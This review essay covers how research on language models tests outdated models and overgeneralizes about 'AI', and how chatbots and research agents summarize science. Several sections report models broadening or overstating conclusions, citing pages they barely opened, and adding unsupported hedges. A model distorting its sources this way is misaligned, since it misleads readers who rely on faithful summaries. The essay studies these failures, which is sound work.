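They searched OpenAlex, a large index of academic work, for records from January 2022 to April 2026 that matched "large language model" or a name such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. After they removed duplicates, non-English papers and most unreviewed work, 112,303 records remained. A language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, then read each title and abstract and kept the 18,574 papers in which researchers had tested at least one named language model on a practical task and reported a numerical result. A check of other records in two subject areas suggested that the search had found about 60% of the eligible papers in those areas.

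Gringras and Salahshoor used the Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, to compare the tested models with the best ones available. Different models are tested on different benchmarks, so their average scores aren't comparable. Epoch AI instead estimates each model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty together, so that a good score on a hard test counts for more than the same score on an easy one. Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 points on the resulting scale and GPT-5 has 150, and only the differences between scores are meaningful.

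A paper's gap is the score of the best publicly available model on the day of the test, minus the score of the best model the researchers tested. If the best model they tested was Claude 3.7 Sonnet (142.0) and the best available was Claude Opus 4.5 (149.9), the gap is 7.9 points.

Testing an older model or a lower-tier one, such as GPT-4o mini when GPT-4o was available, increases the index gap. Researchers can also fail to report settings, such as whether the model could use tools or reason at length before answering. The index gap doesn't capture these omissions, because Epoch AI uses each model's best score across settings. Gringras and Salahshoor instead recorded which settings researchers reported.

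### How far behind the tested models were

The median gap was 10.45 points across the 12,668 papers whose models had an index score. That is 1.3 times the difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, and a little less than the difference between GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 (12.63 points). The middle half of the papers had gaps between 1.12 and 16.72 points. In 17% of the papers, the researchers had tested the best model available.

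The median depends heavily on when the tests took place, and only 18.4% of the papers with readable full text give a date. For the rest, Gringras and Salahshoor assumed the tests took place 180 days before publication.

| Test date | Median gap |
|---|---|
| Assumed to be the day of publication | 14.84 |
| Assumed to be 180 days earlier (main estimate) | 10.45 |
| Assumed to be 365 days earlier | 3.83 |
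| Stated in the paper (746 papers) | 3.52 |

The main estimate is probably too high. Gringras and Salahshoor chose 180 days because that is roughly the usual time between submitting a paper and publishing it. This leaves no time for analysis or writing, so most of the tests must have happened earlier, when the best available model was weaker. The 746 papers with stated dates avoid this problem, but they may not be typical. Medical researchers stated a date more often than coding researchers (28% versus 5%), and authors who are careful about dates may also be careful to test newer models.

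Vague model names also raise the estimate. When an abstract mentioned only "ChatGPT", the main analysis treated it as GPT-3.5 Turbo from June 2023. Gringras and Salahshoor could check this assumption in 189 papers whose full text named the model. It had made the gap too large in 119 and too small in none. Excluding all papers that used the bare name lowers the median to 7.49.

The top row of the table may be the most relevant to readers, because it approximates how far behind the tested model was when the paper came out. Gringras and Salahshoor put a typical jump between model generations at about 12 points. So researchers may often have chosen a model only moderately behind the best and still published results more than a generation old.

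The gap grew by an average of 4.07 points a year, though not steadily. The median gap was 12.63 points for papers from 2023, 2.21 for those from 2024 and 14.01 for those from 2025 onwards. The gap probably dipped in 2024 because researchers tested GPT-4 most that year, and it had stayed near the top for about a year. Journal articles had a median gap of 12.63 points, compared with 2.91 for preprints.

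The separate figure for lower-tier models is less useful. Among 4,014 papers where a better model from the same family was available, the median difference was 12.63 points. But only papers with a positive difference were included, and 2,588 of them involve the same pair, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4.

Two other teams measured how far research lags behind current models in time instead of ability. *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif, 2026) found that the average time from a model's release to the publication of a medical paper about it rose from four months in early 2023 to eighteen in mid-2026. Randomized trials had a median lag of 21 months, compared with three for preprints. The paper attributes the trials' longer lag to the choice of model rather than the length of trials, because 62% of the trials tested a discontinued model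 family and the rest were no further behind than other studies. This doesn't rule out trial length, since a team that chose ChatGPT when it was current and took two years to finish would also be in the discontinued group. The comparison with other studies also relies on only 22 trials.

*When Technology Outruns Science* (Gabashvili, 2026) examined 1,845 evaluations. Among those from 2026 whose model had a known successor, 97% were published after the successor's release. Faster peer review would help only a little, because the successor was already out when journals received 80.6% of the articles they published after its release.

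### Settings that authors leave out

Only 2.2% of abstracts on models with a reasoning mode (23 of 1,044) stated whether it was on. In this mode, a model works through intermediate steps before it answers, which can greatly improve its results on hard problems. Abstracts have little room for settings, so the rate in full texts, only 21.2% (111 of 524), is more worrying. For most of these papers, readers can't tell whether a failure reflects the model's limits or the reasoning mode being off.

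Gringras and Salahshoor illustrate how much such choices could matter by reducing a score of 80.8% on a coding benchmark to 9.9% in nine steps. Only three of the steps rest on direct measurements from that benchmark, and each of those also switches to an older model, so the example can't establish how much of the fall comes from settings alone.

### Conclusions about "AI" as a whole

Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that 52.5% of the abstracts make a class-level claim, a conclusion about "AI" or "language models" in general (95% interval 47.3 to 57.9%). DeepSeek's own labels gave a lower figure of about 42%. When the team compared its labels with those of two human coders, it had caught about three-quarters of the class-level claims and wrongly flagged about 5% of the other abstracts. If the true share is p, then roughly

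0.42 = 0.75p + 0.05(1 − p)

which gives p = 0.53. Their actual correction is more elaborate but gives nearly the same answer. The result also depends on the human coders, since using only one coder's labels as the standard gives 50.2% and using only the other's gives 58.6%. "About half" is as precise as the evidence allows. The uncorrected labels also suggest that class-level claims are becoming more common, with the odds rising by 23% a year.

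A claim about a whole class of models can be justified. Researchers who test ten leading models from several companies have much better grounds for writing about "language models" than researchers who test one cheap model, but the audit counts both the same way. Gringras and Salahshoor come closer to identifying the serious cases when they combine their criteria. In 8.9% of papers (790 of 8,921) in fields where a human comparison would be expected, the tested model was at least 12 points behind, the testing or reporting of settings was inadequate, and the authors drew a class-level conclusion without comparing the model with people. A looser definition raises the rate to 36.8%.

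### Negative findings and older models

Gringras and Salahshoor tested whether researchers who report failures tend to use older models. They compared papers with negative and positive conclusions, allowing for field, year and journal, and found no statistically significant difference in how far the tested models were from the frontier, meaning the best model available. The models in the negative papers were 0.29 points closer to the frontier, with an interval from 0.79 points closer to 0.20 points further away.

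The interval is narrow enough to make a large overall asymmetry unlikely, but opposite patterns in journals and preprints may be cancelling out. In journals, the negative papers had tested models 0.90 points further behind, while in preprints the models they tested were 1.72 points closer. The team ran many comparisons without correcting for their number, so either difference could be due to chance. The labels for positive and negative conclusions also agreed with the human coders slightly less than the team had required in advance.

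Even without an asymmetry in the models, old failures mislead more than old successes. Newer models can usually do what an older model could, but they may also succeed where it failed. The sentence "language models fail at clinical diagnosis" can therefore overgeneralize from the models tested and also understate what current models can do.

An abstract that generalizes from a model behind the frontier may still be correct, because the newest model might fail at the same task. Gringras and Salahshoor acknowledge this ("Distance from the frontier is not distance from truth"), and they did not re-run any of the tests. They also didn't measure how readers interpret the abstracts or follow any claim through later citations.

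### Underclaiming before ChatGPT

Concern about outdated failures is older than ChatGPT. In *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, Bowman (2021) argued that researchers trying to avoid hype often underclaimed, meaning they described the best systems as less capable than they were.

The main example was a 2017 experiment in which researchers altered reading-comprehension questions by adding text that confused models but not people. The score of the best system they tested fell from 81 to 39. By 2019, a newer system scored 89 on the original questions and 69 on the altered ones. Yet a prominent later paper cited the 2017 result as evidence about "current deep learning systems".

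Other researchers cited results from tests of questions that a particular model had already got wrong. That model would score close to zero on such a test however able it was, so a low score by it or a similar model is weak evidence that the model lacks ability. Others turned a philosophical argument, that a system trained only on text can't learn meaning, into a claim about how well models perform.

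Bowman also sampled ten papers from a 2021 conference that analysed the weaknesses of language models. None covered a model newer than summer 2019, and five covered only BERT, released in 2018. On one test of common sense, BERT did slightly worse than chance, while a newer model with a similar design scored 96%. A reader who surveyed the field would have been comparing the successes of new systems with the failures of old ones.

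According to Bowman, underclaiming makes researchers less credible to companies that can see a system working, which makes it harder to warn them about real harms such as bias, and it also leaves society less prepared for more capable systems. The examples are good evidence that the practice existed, but Bowman chose most of them by hand and didn't measure how common the practice was or whether it had changed anyone's forecast.

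Bowman proposed that reports of a failure state what kind of model failed, whether it was much weaker than the best available, and whether the test was designed to trick it. Gringras and Salahshoor propose a 13-item checklist and want journals to reject papers that omit the exact model version, the level of capability the claim is about or, where relevant, whether reasoning was on. They estimate that these details would take about two sentences. The three required items don't include the test date, although missing dates are the main reason their own median is so uncertain. A separate version of the checklist does require the date, and they have not yet reconciled the two.

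An abstract could replace "language models fail at clinical diagnosis" with "GPT-4o mini, tested in March 2025 without web search or other tools, missed the diagnosis in most cases; we did not test larger or newer models."

### How a growing lag distorts a forecast

Suppose the best models improve at a steady rate r, and results published at time t describe models from L years earlier. A reader who assumes those results are current will estimate ability as r(t − L). If the lag stays constant, the reader underestimates current ability by rL but gets the rate of progress right. If the lag grows by g years every year, the reader will estimate the rate of progress as only r(1 − g).

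Bin Tareaf and colleagues found that the lag in medical papers grew by about 0.33 years per year, so a reader who relied on those papers would see AI improving at about 67% of its real speed. Gringras and Salahshoor's figures give a similar result. The frontier rose by about 12.5 index points a year while the gap widened by 4.07, so the tested models improved at about 67% of the frontier's pace. The close match is partly luck, since other assumptions about test dates give results from 52% to 85%. The calculation assumes a reader who learns about AI only from these papers and never looks up when a model came out. Few professional forecasters are that isolated, so the effect on them should be smaller.

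Exaggerated claims about new methods have the opposite effect and raise expectations too far. If a forecaster adds up the gains that authors report in abstracts, the total will be too high when some gains came from weak baselines or lucky runs, as in research on reasoning, or when several methods fix the same weakness. This error need not cancel the one caused by outdated failures, because inflated gains affect estimates of how quickly new methods will improve models, while outdated failures affect estimates of what models can already do.

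### Forecasts built on benchmarks

Many forecasters work from benchmark scores rather than from authors' descriptions of them. *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* describes one such method, which predicts when AI will match the best programmers by extending a trend in the length of the tasks AI can complete. The evaluation group METR measured this trend, using the time a task takes people as its length. The wording of abstracts does not directly affect the calculation.

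A claim about all AI based on one model can still affect what forecasters think benchmark scores mean. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* points out that two people can expect the same scores and disagree about when AI will match humans, because one of them considers benchmarks a poor guide to real work. Studies of AI in medicine or law are obvious evidence on how well benchmarks reflect real work, so a claim about all AI in their abstracts could change a forecaster's timeline without changing the scores they expect.

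Forecasters have often underestimated how well AI systems would score. In a 2022 tournament, 169 experts and superforecasters (people with strong records in earlier forecasting contests) gave low probabilities to the AI results that later occurred, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

| What happened | Probability from experts | Probability from superforecasters |
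|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (knowledge across many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (long reading passages) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level result at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Outdated failures in the literature could have contributed to these errors, but the results don't establish this. The participants were too optimistic about hydrogen and carbon capture, so they weren't simply cautious about all technology. The experts presumably read more AI papers than the superforecasters, so they might have done worse if reading those papers were the main cause. The experts did better, but they may also have known more about unpublished progress.

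A more recent case suggests that forecasters can fall behind even when they start from current data. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) introduced a panel of 339 experts that collects forecasts every month. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, panellists predicted the longest software task that AI would complete with 80% success by the end of 2026. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April, and the median expert predicted 3.4 hours. On 8 May, METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes for a new model, so most of the predicted increase had happened in under three weeks. The wording of abstracts probably doesn't explain this forecast, because it started from the latest score.

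### Forecasts built on reading

Papers can influence surveys of researchers more, because respondents can draw on anything they remember. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that the median date for high-level machine intelligence (roughly, AI that can do every task better and more cheaply than people) moved from 2061 in a survey published in 2018 to 2047 in a 2023 survey. The medians don't show whether respondents had been reading abstracts, using chatbots or talking to colleagues. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel also collects written reasons for its forecasts, so researchers could search those for cited papers and check which models the papers had tested.

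Policy reports depend more openly on published research. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) synthesizes the scientific evidence on what general-purpose AI can do and the risks it poses. Reports like this are exposed to the problem Bowman described, because reviewers may present a new model's successes alongside an older model's failures. Over 100 experts contributed to this one, and many would know which results were old. Measuring how much abstracts influenced the report would require tracing its statements about capability back to the models researchers tested.

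Automated forecasters may be the most likely to be misled by such abstracts. Some search for relevant text and prompt a language model to estimate a probability from it. If the search returns only abstracts, the model will rarely have the information to correct for the age of the results, since about 3% of the abstracts in the Frontier Lag audit gave a test date. A name such as GPT-4o mini may help the model date a result, but some abstracts mention only "AI".

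Claims about AI in general could plausibly distort these forecasts, but neither Bowman nor Gringras and Salahshoor tested this. Researchers could test it directly with an experiment like the cancer one. They would give an automated forecaster two versions of the same abstract, one concluding that "AI" failed at a task and the other naming the model, its settings and the test date, and compare its predictions of when AI will succeed.

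## Chatbot summaries of journal articles

Chatbots can overgeneralize a paper's findings when they summarize it, much as authors do when they test one model and then write about "AI". For example, a chatbot may turn a careful statement about one group of patients into a rule for everyone. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, measured how often this happens by comparing the conclusions in 4,900 summaries from ten models with those in the original texts. Because they used the original wording as their standard, they did not count overgeneralizations that a summary repeated from the abstract.

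### What counted as a broader conclusion

Peters and Chin-Yee took the 25 most recent research abstracts, counting back from December 2023, from each of eight journals. Four were medical journals, such as *The Lancet*, and four were multidisciplinary journals, such as *Nature*. The models wrote 4,300 summaries of these 200 abstracts. Three of the models also wrote 600 summaries of 100 full articles on clinical studies.

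Two coders marked a text as "generalized" if at least one of its claims about results was a generic, was in the present tense, or recommended an action. A generic is an unquantified statement about a whole category, such as "statins reduce cardiovascular events". The coders marked all other texts as "restricted". The examples below show each kind of shift.

| Shift | Original abstract | Chatbot summary |
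|---|---|---|
| To a generic | After hip or knee replacement, patients on aspirin had more blood clots within 90 days than patients on enoxaparin | "enoxaparin is more effective than aspirin" (LLaMA 3.3) |
| To the present tense | Coffee "did not result in significantly more" early heartbeats | Coffee "does not significantly increase" them (GPT-3.5) |
| To a recommendation | Results "supporting the use of the Mediterranean diet" for heart patients | The diet "should be considered" (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) |

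A third researcher coded 100 of the texts without knowing which came from chatbots. Agreement, corrected for chance, was between 0.79 and 0.95. That is much higher than in most studies of spin, probably because tense is easier to recognize than exaggeration.

The coding counts a summary as one overgeneralization whether the shift is trivial or serious. The coffee summary would mislead almost nobody. In a more worrying case, the original abstract reported that dulaglutide, at either of two weekly doses, controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes but had no effect on body mass index. LLaMA 3.3's summary described the drug as "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients.

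### Results by model

All ten models summarized the 100 medical abstracts, 20 of which had a generalized conclusion. The table gives the number of summaries with a generalized conclusion. The simple prompt only asked for a summary, the step-by-step prompt told the model to take a deep breath and work through the problem in steps, and the accuracy prompt told it not to introduce inaccuracies.

| Model | Simple prompt | Step-by-step prompt | Accuracy prompt |
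|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34 | 37 | 46 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 50 | 56 |
| LLaMA 2 70B | 51 | not tested | not tested |
| Claude 2 | 19 | not tested | not tested |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 75 | 80 |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41 | not tested | not tested |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89 | 76 | 93 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 39 | 24 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40 | not tested | not tested |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 68 | 87 |

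These are net figures. With the simple prompt, LLaMA 3.3 broadened the conclusions of 71 abstracts and narrowed those of two, which raised the number of unrestricted conclusions from 20 to 89. Only 80 abstracts had a restricted conclusion to begin with, so it broadened nearly nine in ten of them.

Peters and Chin-Yee report that six of the ten models were significantly more likely than the abstracts to generalize, and that they did not observe this tendency in Claude. The evidence for exempting Claude 3.7 Sonnet is thin. Its summaries had generalized conclusions twice as often as the abstracts. It produced 40 generalized summaries and ChatGPT-4.5 produced 41, but the P values were .064 and .047, so only ChatGPT-4.5 was counted among the six. Neither result meets the stricter threshold of .025 that the researchers set for this analysis. Treating Claude's nonsignificant result as no effect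 is the same mistake that many authors make when reporting disappointing trials.

The study's abstract also states that newer models tended to do worse. LLaMA fits that pattern, as does Claude if the small differences are real, but the newest GPT model does not. With the simple prompt, DeepSeek also did slightly better than GPT-4 Turbo and LLaMA 2. Peters and Chin-Yee suspect that developers train newer models on the preferences of human raters, who may reward confident and widely applicable answers, but did not test this.

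The rates in the table apply only to the 100 medical abstracts. Subtracting the medical counts from the totals for all 200 abstracts shows that 88 of the 100 multidisciplinary abstracts already had a generalized conclusion. With the simple prompt, the number of summaries of these abstracts with a generalized conclusion was 88, 91, 83 and 86 for the four older models. There was no overall increase, but there was little room for one. The newer models did not summarize these abstracts. Leading medical journals often prefer the past tense for results, which may be why their abstracts left much more room for generalization.

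The headline rates seem to reflect mostly how often a chatbot changed "was" to "is", though it sometimes dropped important limits at the same time. For the older models, Peters and Chin-Yee counted each kind of shift separately. In all eight combinations of model and prompt, exactly as many summaries became generalized as moved from past to present tense. The definitions make this likely, since generics are also in the present tense.

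### Odds and frequency

Peters and Chin-Yee write that LLaMA 3.3's summaries were 39 times more likely to contain generalized conclusions. This figure is an odds ratio. It can't be a ratio of frequencies, because 20% of the abstracts had such conclusions, and 39 times 20% is 780%. An odds ratio exceeds the ratio of frequencies when an outcome is common, as in the earlier survival example.

Odds for the abstracts: 20 / 80 = 0.25

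Odds for LLaMA 3.3's summaries: 89 / 11 = 8.09

Odds ratio: 8.09 / 0.25 = 32

Ratio of frequencies: 89% / 20% = 4.5

LLaMA 3.3's summaries were therefore about 4.5 times as likely to have a generalized conclusion. The odds ratio is much larger because the odds are calculated by dividing by the number of its summaries without such a conclusion, which was only 11. The ratio of frequencies could not have exceeded 5 even if every summary had been generalized, whereas the odds ratio has no upper limit.

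The crude odds ratio of 32 became 39 because the study used a regression that adjusts for the prompt and the temperature and gives each abstract its own baseline. Such models usually produce odds ratios further from 1 than crude ones. The calculation is fine, but describing the result as "39 times more likely" makes an already large effect sound almost nine times larger than it is.

### Asking for accuracy

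The accuracy prompt made most of the models that received it more likely to generalize conclusions. Overall, it raised the odds of a generalized conclusion by a factor of 1.90 (confidence interval 1.11 to 3.26). Peters and Chin-Yee describe this as "about twice as likely", which again confuses odds with frequency. Only DeepSeek's rate came close to doubling, from 46% to 87%. ChatGPT-4o's rose from 65% to 80% and GPT-4 Turbo's from 50% to 56%, while LLaMA 3.3's was already close to the maximum.

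Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the exception, falling from 31% to 24%. The drop is small enough to be chance, and neither of the other Claude models received the accuracy prompt, so it isn't good evidence that the prompt helps Claude models in general.

Nobody knows why the prompt backfired. Peters and Chin-Yee compare the effect to people trying not to think of a pink elephant and then thinking of it more, but they acknowledge that this explanation is untested for language models. If the prompt also led to longer summaries, that alone could have raised the rate, because a single generalized claim was enough for a whole summary to be counted as generalized.

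The sampling temperature, which sets how random the wording is, had a larger effect. At temperature 0, the odds of a generalized conclusion were 76% lower than at 0.7. If 60% of summaries were generalized at 0.7, about 26% would be at 0. The comparison used only 400 of the 4,900 summaries. The advice to lower the temperature is also of little use to most people, because chatbot websites often don't offer the setting.

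### The comparison with expert summaries

All 100 clinical articles also had summaries in *NEJM Journal Watch*, where medical experts summarize new research for other doctors, so the chatbots could be compared with human writers. The experts' summaries did not differ significantly from the articles in how often they contained generalized conclusions. The odds of a generalized conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the chatbots' summaries as in the experts' (interval 3.06 to 7.70).

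How much more often the chatbots generalized depends on the experts' rate. If the experts generalized in 5% of their summaries, an odds ratio of 4.85 would mean the chatbots did so in 20%, or four times as often. If the experts' rate were 30%, the chatbots' would be 68%, or a little more than twice as often.

The models also varied widely around this average. Converting the study's regression coefficients gives odds ratios of about 2 for GPT-4 Turbo accessed through its programming interface, 17 for ChatGPT-4o and 29 for DeepSeek. Three rounds with the same version of ChatGPT-4 gave 3.5, 3.2 and 6.5, so even one model's figure is only approximate. The comparison did not include Claude models, which had stayed closest to the abstracts.

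*Journal Watch* is also a demanding standard, because its writers know the field and have little reason to oversell. Press officers have more reason to, and almost half of the press releases about trials in the EurekAlert! study contained spin. The result is good evidence that some popular chatbots generalized more than specialists did in 2024 and early 2025, but it doesn't show that the chatbots were worse than the news stories and press releases from which most people learn about research.

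### From "broader" to "inaccurate"

Peters and Chin-Yee define an overgeneralization only as a conclusion broader than the one in the original text, and they state that they "did not assess" whether the original's own generalizations were warranted. *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings*, Utrecht University's news item about the study, reports the result as models producing "inaccurate conclusions" in up to 73% of cases.

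That changes the claim in two ways. A broader conclusion may be accurate, as "statins reduce cardiovascular events" is, and the study did not test which generalizations were accurate. The 73% is also the worst result, from LLaMA 3.3 with the accuracy prompt. With the same prompt, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's net increase was 4%. "Up to 73 per cent" is correct but, like "up to 6 points" in the invented abstract, gives only the largest figure.

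Some of the exaggeration in the university's news item came from the paper itself, which Peters and Chin-Yee conclude by describing "greater inaccuracies in generalization" in newer models. The news item also reports that chatbots were nearly five times as likely as "their human counterparts" to generalize, which treats odds as likelihood and a small group of medical experts as people in general.

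Live Science's *AI chatbots oversimplify scientific studies and gloss over critical details* kept the word "experts" but introduced other errors. It attributed the fivefold difference to ChatGPT, Llama and DeepSeek in an analysis of 4,900 summaries, but that comparison used 600 summaries and included no Llama model.

### When a broader conclusion is justified

Peters and Chin-Yee accept that science depends on generalizing and that readers want to know what a result means for them, but reply that someone who asks for a summary of a text has not asked for a new conclusion. This is a good argument about faithfulness, but it doesn't show that the reader ends up with a false belief.

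Grawitch argues in *AI Overgeneralizes Science* that abstracts in elite medical journals are among the most cautious texts scientists write, while discussion sections routinely go well beyond the data. Readers expect a summary to interpret a little, he says, so measuring it against an abstract will make ordinary inference look like error. On this view, the study measures how closely a summary follows a text, and can't show where reasonable inference ends and exaggeration begins.

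He is right about what the study measured. But his view of the abstract as the cautious part of a paper is less certain, because Thelwall found that abstracts outside the social sciences and humanities tend to make stronger claims than the discussions that follow them. If abstracts often claim too much already, a chatbot that makes even stronger claims is more likely to be exaggerating than interpreting. Another team could settle this by checking a sample of the broadened summaries against the full papers, as auditors of spin do, and counting how many go beyond the evidence. They would not need to collect anything new, because Peters and Chin-Yee have published all their summaries.

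### Newer models

The newest models in the study date from early 2025, and developers have replaced all of them since. There appears to be no formal replication on models from late 2025 or 2026. The closest is an informal check by Grawitch, who used the study's three prompts to have ChatGPT 5.2 Instant and Claude Sonnet 4.5 summarize Peters and Chin-Yee's own article. The same kinds of generalization did not reliably appear in the summaries. He calls the test anecdotal, and one article is not enough to establish a rate.

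Other studies have used recent models for related tasks without checking whether the models broadened the conclusions. In *Confidence without consensus?*, Hack, Resnik and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3 Flash write new abstracts for 15 urology papers. Eight urologists rated these about as credible as the originals. *No significant differences between large language model prompting strategies and human experts* covers summaries of a single consensus statement on knee rehabilitation.

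The best evidence on current models comes from a harder task, in which systems search the web and write long reports with citations. In *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026) had a language model collect evidence for and against each main claim from the documents the report cited, then score the claim from 1 (matches the evidence) to 5. A score of 3 or more meant the claim was materially too strong or too broad. On one set of research questions, 27% of claims from GPT-5.6 Sol scored 3 or more, compared with 52% from Claude Opus 5.5 and 93% from Gemini Deep Research.

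These rates are probably too high, because a person who rescored a sample of claims agreed with only 62% of the judge's scores of 3 or more. They also aren't comparable with the 2025 rates, because combining many sources gives a system more ways to overstate than summarizing one. Even so, the new rates make it unlikely that the problem has disappeared. They also cast doubt on Peters and Chin-Yee's advice to prefer Claude, since both Claude models in this test overstated more often than both versions of GPT-5.6.

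Singha Roy and colleagues also tried to remedy the problem by giving two of the systems the full text of the documents the systems had cited, instructions to calibrate their claims to the evidence, or both.

| Share of claims scoring 3 or more | GPT-5.6 Luna | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Usual web search | 29% | 61% |
| With instructions | 26% | 44% |
| With full documents | 23% | 51% |
| With both | 12% | 25% |

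Asking for care therefore helped here, whereas the accuracy prompt of 2025 had backfired. The difference could come from the newer models or from the wording, since telling a model to match its claims to the evidence is more specific than telling it to avoid inaccuracies. Supplying the documents probably mattered because the systems had hardly read them otherwise. Claude Sonnet 5 had opened only 2% of the pages it cited. But even when it was given the full text, without special instructions, half of its claims were still too strong.

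Newer models can also qualify claims too heavily. *Defensive Writing in GPT Models* (Liao, Huang et al., 2026) found that GPT models from GPT-5.5 onwards add unsupported qualifications when asked to revise a paragraph to withstand peer review. GPT-5.5 and GPT-6-astra also added them when asked only for scientific accuracy. A replication of the 2025 study would need to count conclusions that had become too narrow as well as too broad.

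### How laypeople, scientists and models read the same sentence

Whether this matters depends on how readers interpret a broader sentence. In *Generics in science communication*, Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026) tested this with 432 people, 192 with at most an undergraduate degree and 240 with a graduate or professional one. They put the same questions to ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1, in 50 trials each.

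The team took 18 one-sentence conclusions from psychology and medicine and wrote three versions of each, one as a generic, one in the past tense, and one with a hedge ("might" or "the study suggests"). Each participant saw six sentences of each kind. They rated from 1 to 5 how widely each conclusion applied, how credible it was, and how likely they were to read more about it, share it or use it. The table shows how other participants' ratings of the generics differed from laypeople's.

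| Group | Applies widely | Credible | Would read more, share or use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychologists | −0.32 | −0.22 | −0.17 |
| Biomedical researchers | −0.48 | −0.24 | −0.17 (not significant) |
| ChatGPT-5 | +0.25 | +1.05 | +0.55 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | +0.53 | +0.69 | +0.42 |

The models gave the highest ratings on all three questions, although Peters and colleagues had predicted that laypeople would. The gap between scientists and laypeople means that a researcher can write a generic without realizing that the public will interpret it more broadly than the researcher does. Experts from other fields did not differ clearly from laypeople, though there were only about 40 of these experts.

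The models' high ratings may be justified. One of the sentences was about statins lowering the risk of heart attacks and similar events, which a great deal of evidence supports, and DeepSeek often justified its ratings by citing related research. The study had no correct answers to compare the ratings with, so some of the scientists may have been too sceptical. Fifty conversations with one model also vary much less than 50 people do, which makes the models' averages look more precise than they are.

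The team also asked how best to report a significant finding of medium size. Of the people who chose a wording, 64% preferred "this study suggests that XYZ is an effective treatment" and 6% preferred the plain "XYZ is an effective treatment". ChatGPT-5 chose the plain version in 52% of its trials, and DeepSeek in 4%. Peters and colleagues suggest that models write so many generics because they rate them so highly. DeepSeek's answers fit this explanation poorly, since it judged generics to apply more widely than any other group but almost never chose one. Neither model wrote a summary in this study, so the link between how a model rates a sentence and how it summarizes remains untested.

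The results also weaken the case for one of the remedies Peters and Chin-Yee suggested in 2025, which was for developers to make chatbots report findings in the past tense. Because their measure follows tense so closely, this would probably remove most of the overgeneralizations they counted, but readers would notice much less of a change. Across all groups, the past tense lowered ratings of how widely a finding applies by 0.36 points. The published coefficients imply a drop of about three-quarters of a point for psychologists, a quarter of a point for laypeople, and almost nothing for the two models. "Dulaglutide was an effective and safe treatment option" would count as a restricted conclusion, but it still leaves out the doses, the 26 weeks and the lack of any effect on body mass index.

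## Language models given abstracts with and without spin

Peters and Chin-Yee's method could not detect spin that a summary repeated from an abstract. Measuring that requires two versions of the same abstract, one with spin and one without. Boutron's team had prepared 30 such pairs for the 2014 experiment on cancer clinicians, and Yun and colleagues gave all 60 abstracts to 22 language models.

Of the 22 models, seven were general commercial ones, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, eight were general models that anyone can download, and seven were downloadable models with extra medical training. Each model had to decide whether an abstract contained spin, rate the trial, and explain the abstract in plain language.

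### Recognizing spin

The detection prompt included a definition of spin, with emphasis on secondary outcomes and subgroups as examples, and a yes-or-no question. Half of the abstracts contained spin, so guessing would give about 50% accuracy. The models averaged 67%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best with 97% (58 of the 60 abstracts), followed by GPT-4o mini with 85%. The weakest models gave the same answer to every abstract. Medical training didn't help, as the medical models averaged 63%, the other downloadable models 64% and the commercial models 75%.

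The highest scores may overstate how well the models detect spin. Yun and colleagues reproduce text from two of the rewritten abstracts, and both conclude that the treatment "was not more effective". If most of the other 28 use the same phrase, a model could tell the versions apart without comparing any conclusion with its results.

### Rating the treatment

For the second task, the models answered the same five questions as the clinicians, one at a time, with a number from 0 to 10 and no explanation. To measure how much spin raised the rating of the treatment's benefit, the team fitted a separate regression for each model:

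score = β₀ + β₁ × spin

The variable "spin" is 1 for an original abstract and 0 for a rewritten one. With a single yes-or-no predictor, the best-fitting β₀ is the model's average score for the rewritten abstracts, and β₁ is how much higher its average is for the originals. GPT-4o mini's coefficient of 3.57 means it rated the benefit 3.57 points higher, on average, when the abstract contained spin. Unlike simply subtracting the averages, the regression also gives a confidence interval for this difference.

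The average gap across the 22 models was 3.38 points, compared with 0.71 for the clinicians. The models' gaps ranged from 1.24 (BioMedGPT 7B) to 6.05 (AlpaCare 7B), and all but the smallest were above 1.35, the upper limit of the clinicians' confidence interval.

Part of the gap may be reasonable, because the two versions of an abstract don't always contain the same evidence. One trial tested whether an added procedure helps doctors find precancerous changes in the cervix. The original abstract highlights women with mildly abnormal test results. Doctors found such changes in 14.4% of these women with the procedure and 11.4% without it. The P value of .035 comes from a one-sided test, which looks for a difference in only one direction. A standard two-sided test would give about .07. The rewritten version reports the rates for all the women, 21.8% and 19.9%, which did not differ significantly.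 GPT-4o mini gave the original a 7 and the rewritten version a 3. A careful reader might also rate them differently, though perhaps not by four points. But the clinicians saw the same differences in content, so those differences can't explain why the models' ratings changed so much more than the clinicians' did.

The study's abstract describes the models as "across the board more susceptible to spin than humans", which is too broad because the humans in the comparison were people who run or review cancer trials. In the experiment with the imaginary drug Naranex, where most of the readers were students, spin moved the median answer by five points on a seven-point scale. That experiment used a single, heavily spun abstract, but it suggests that the models may be no easier to mislead than inexperienced readers.

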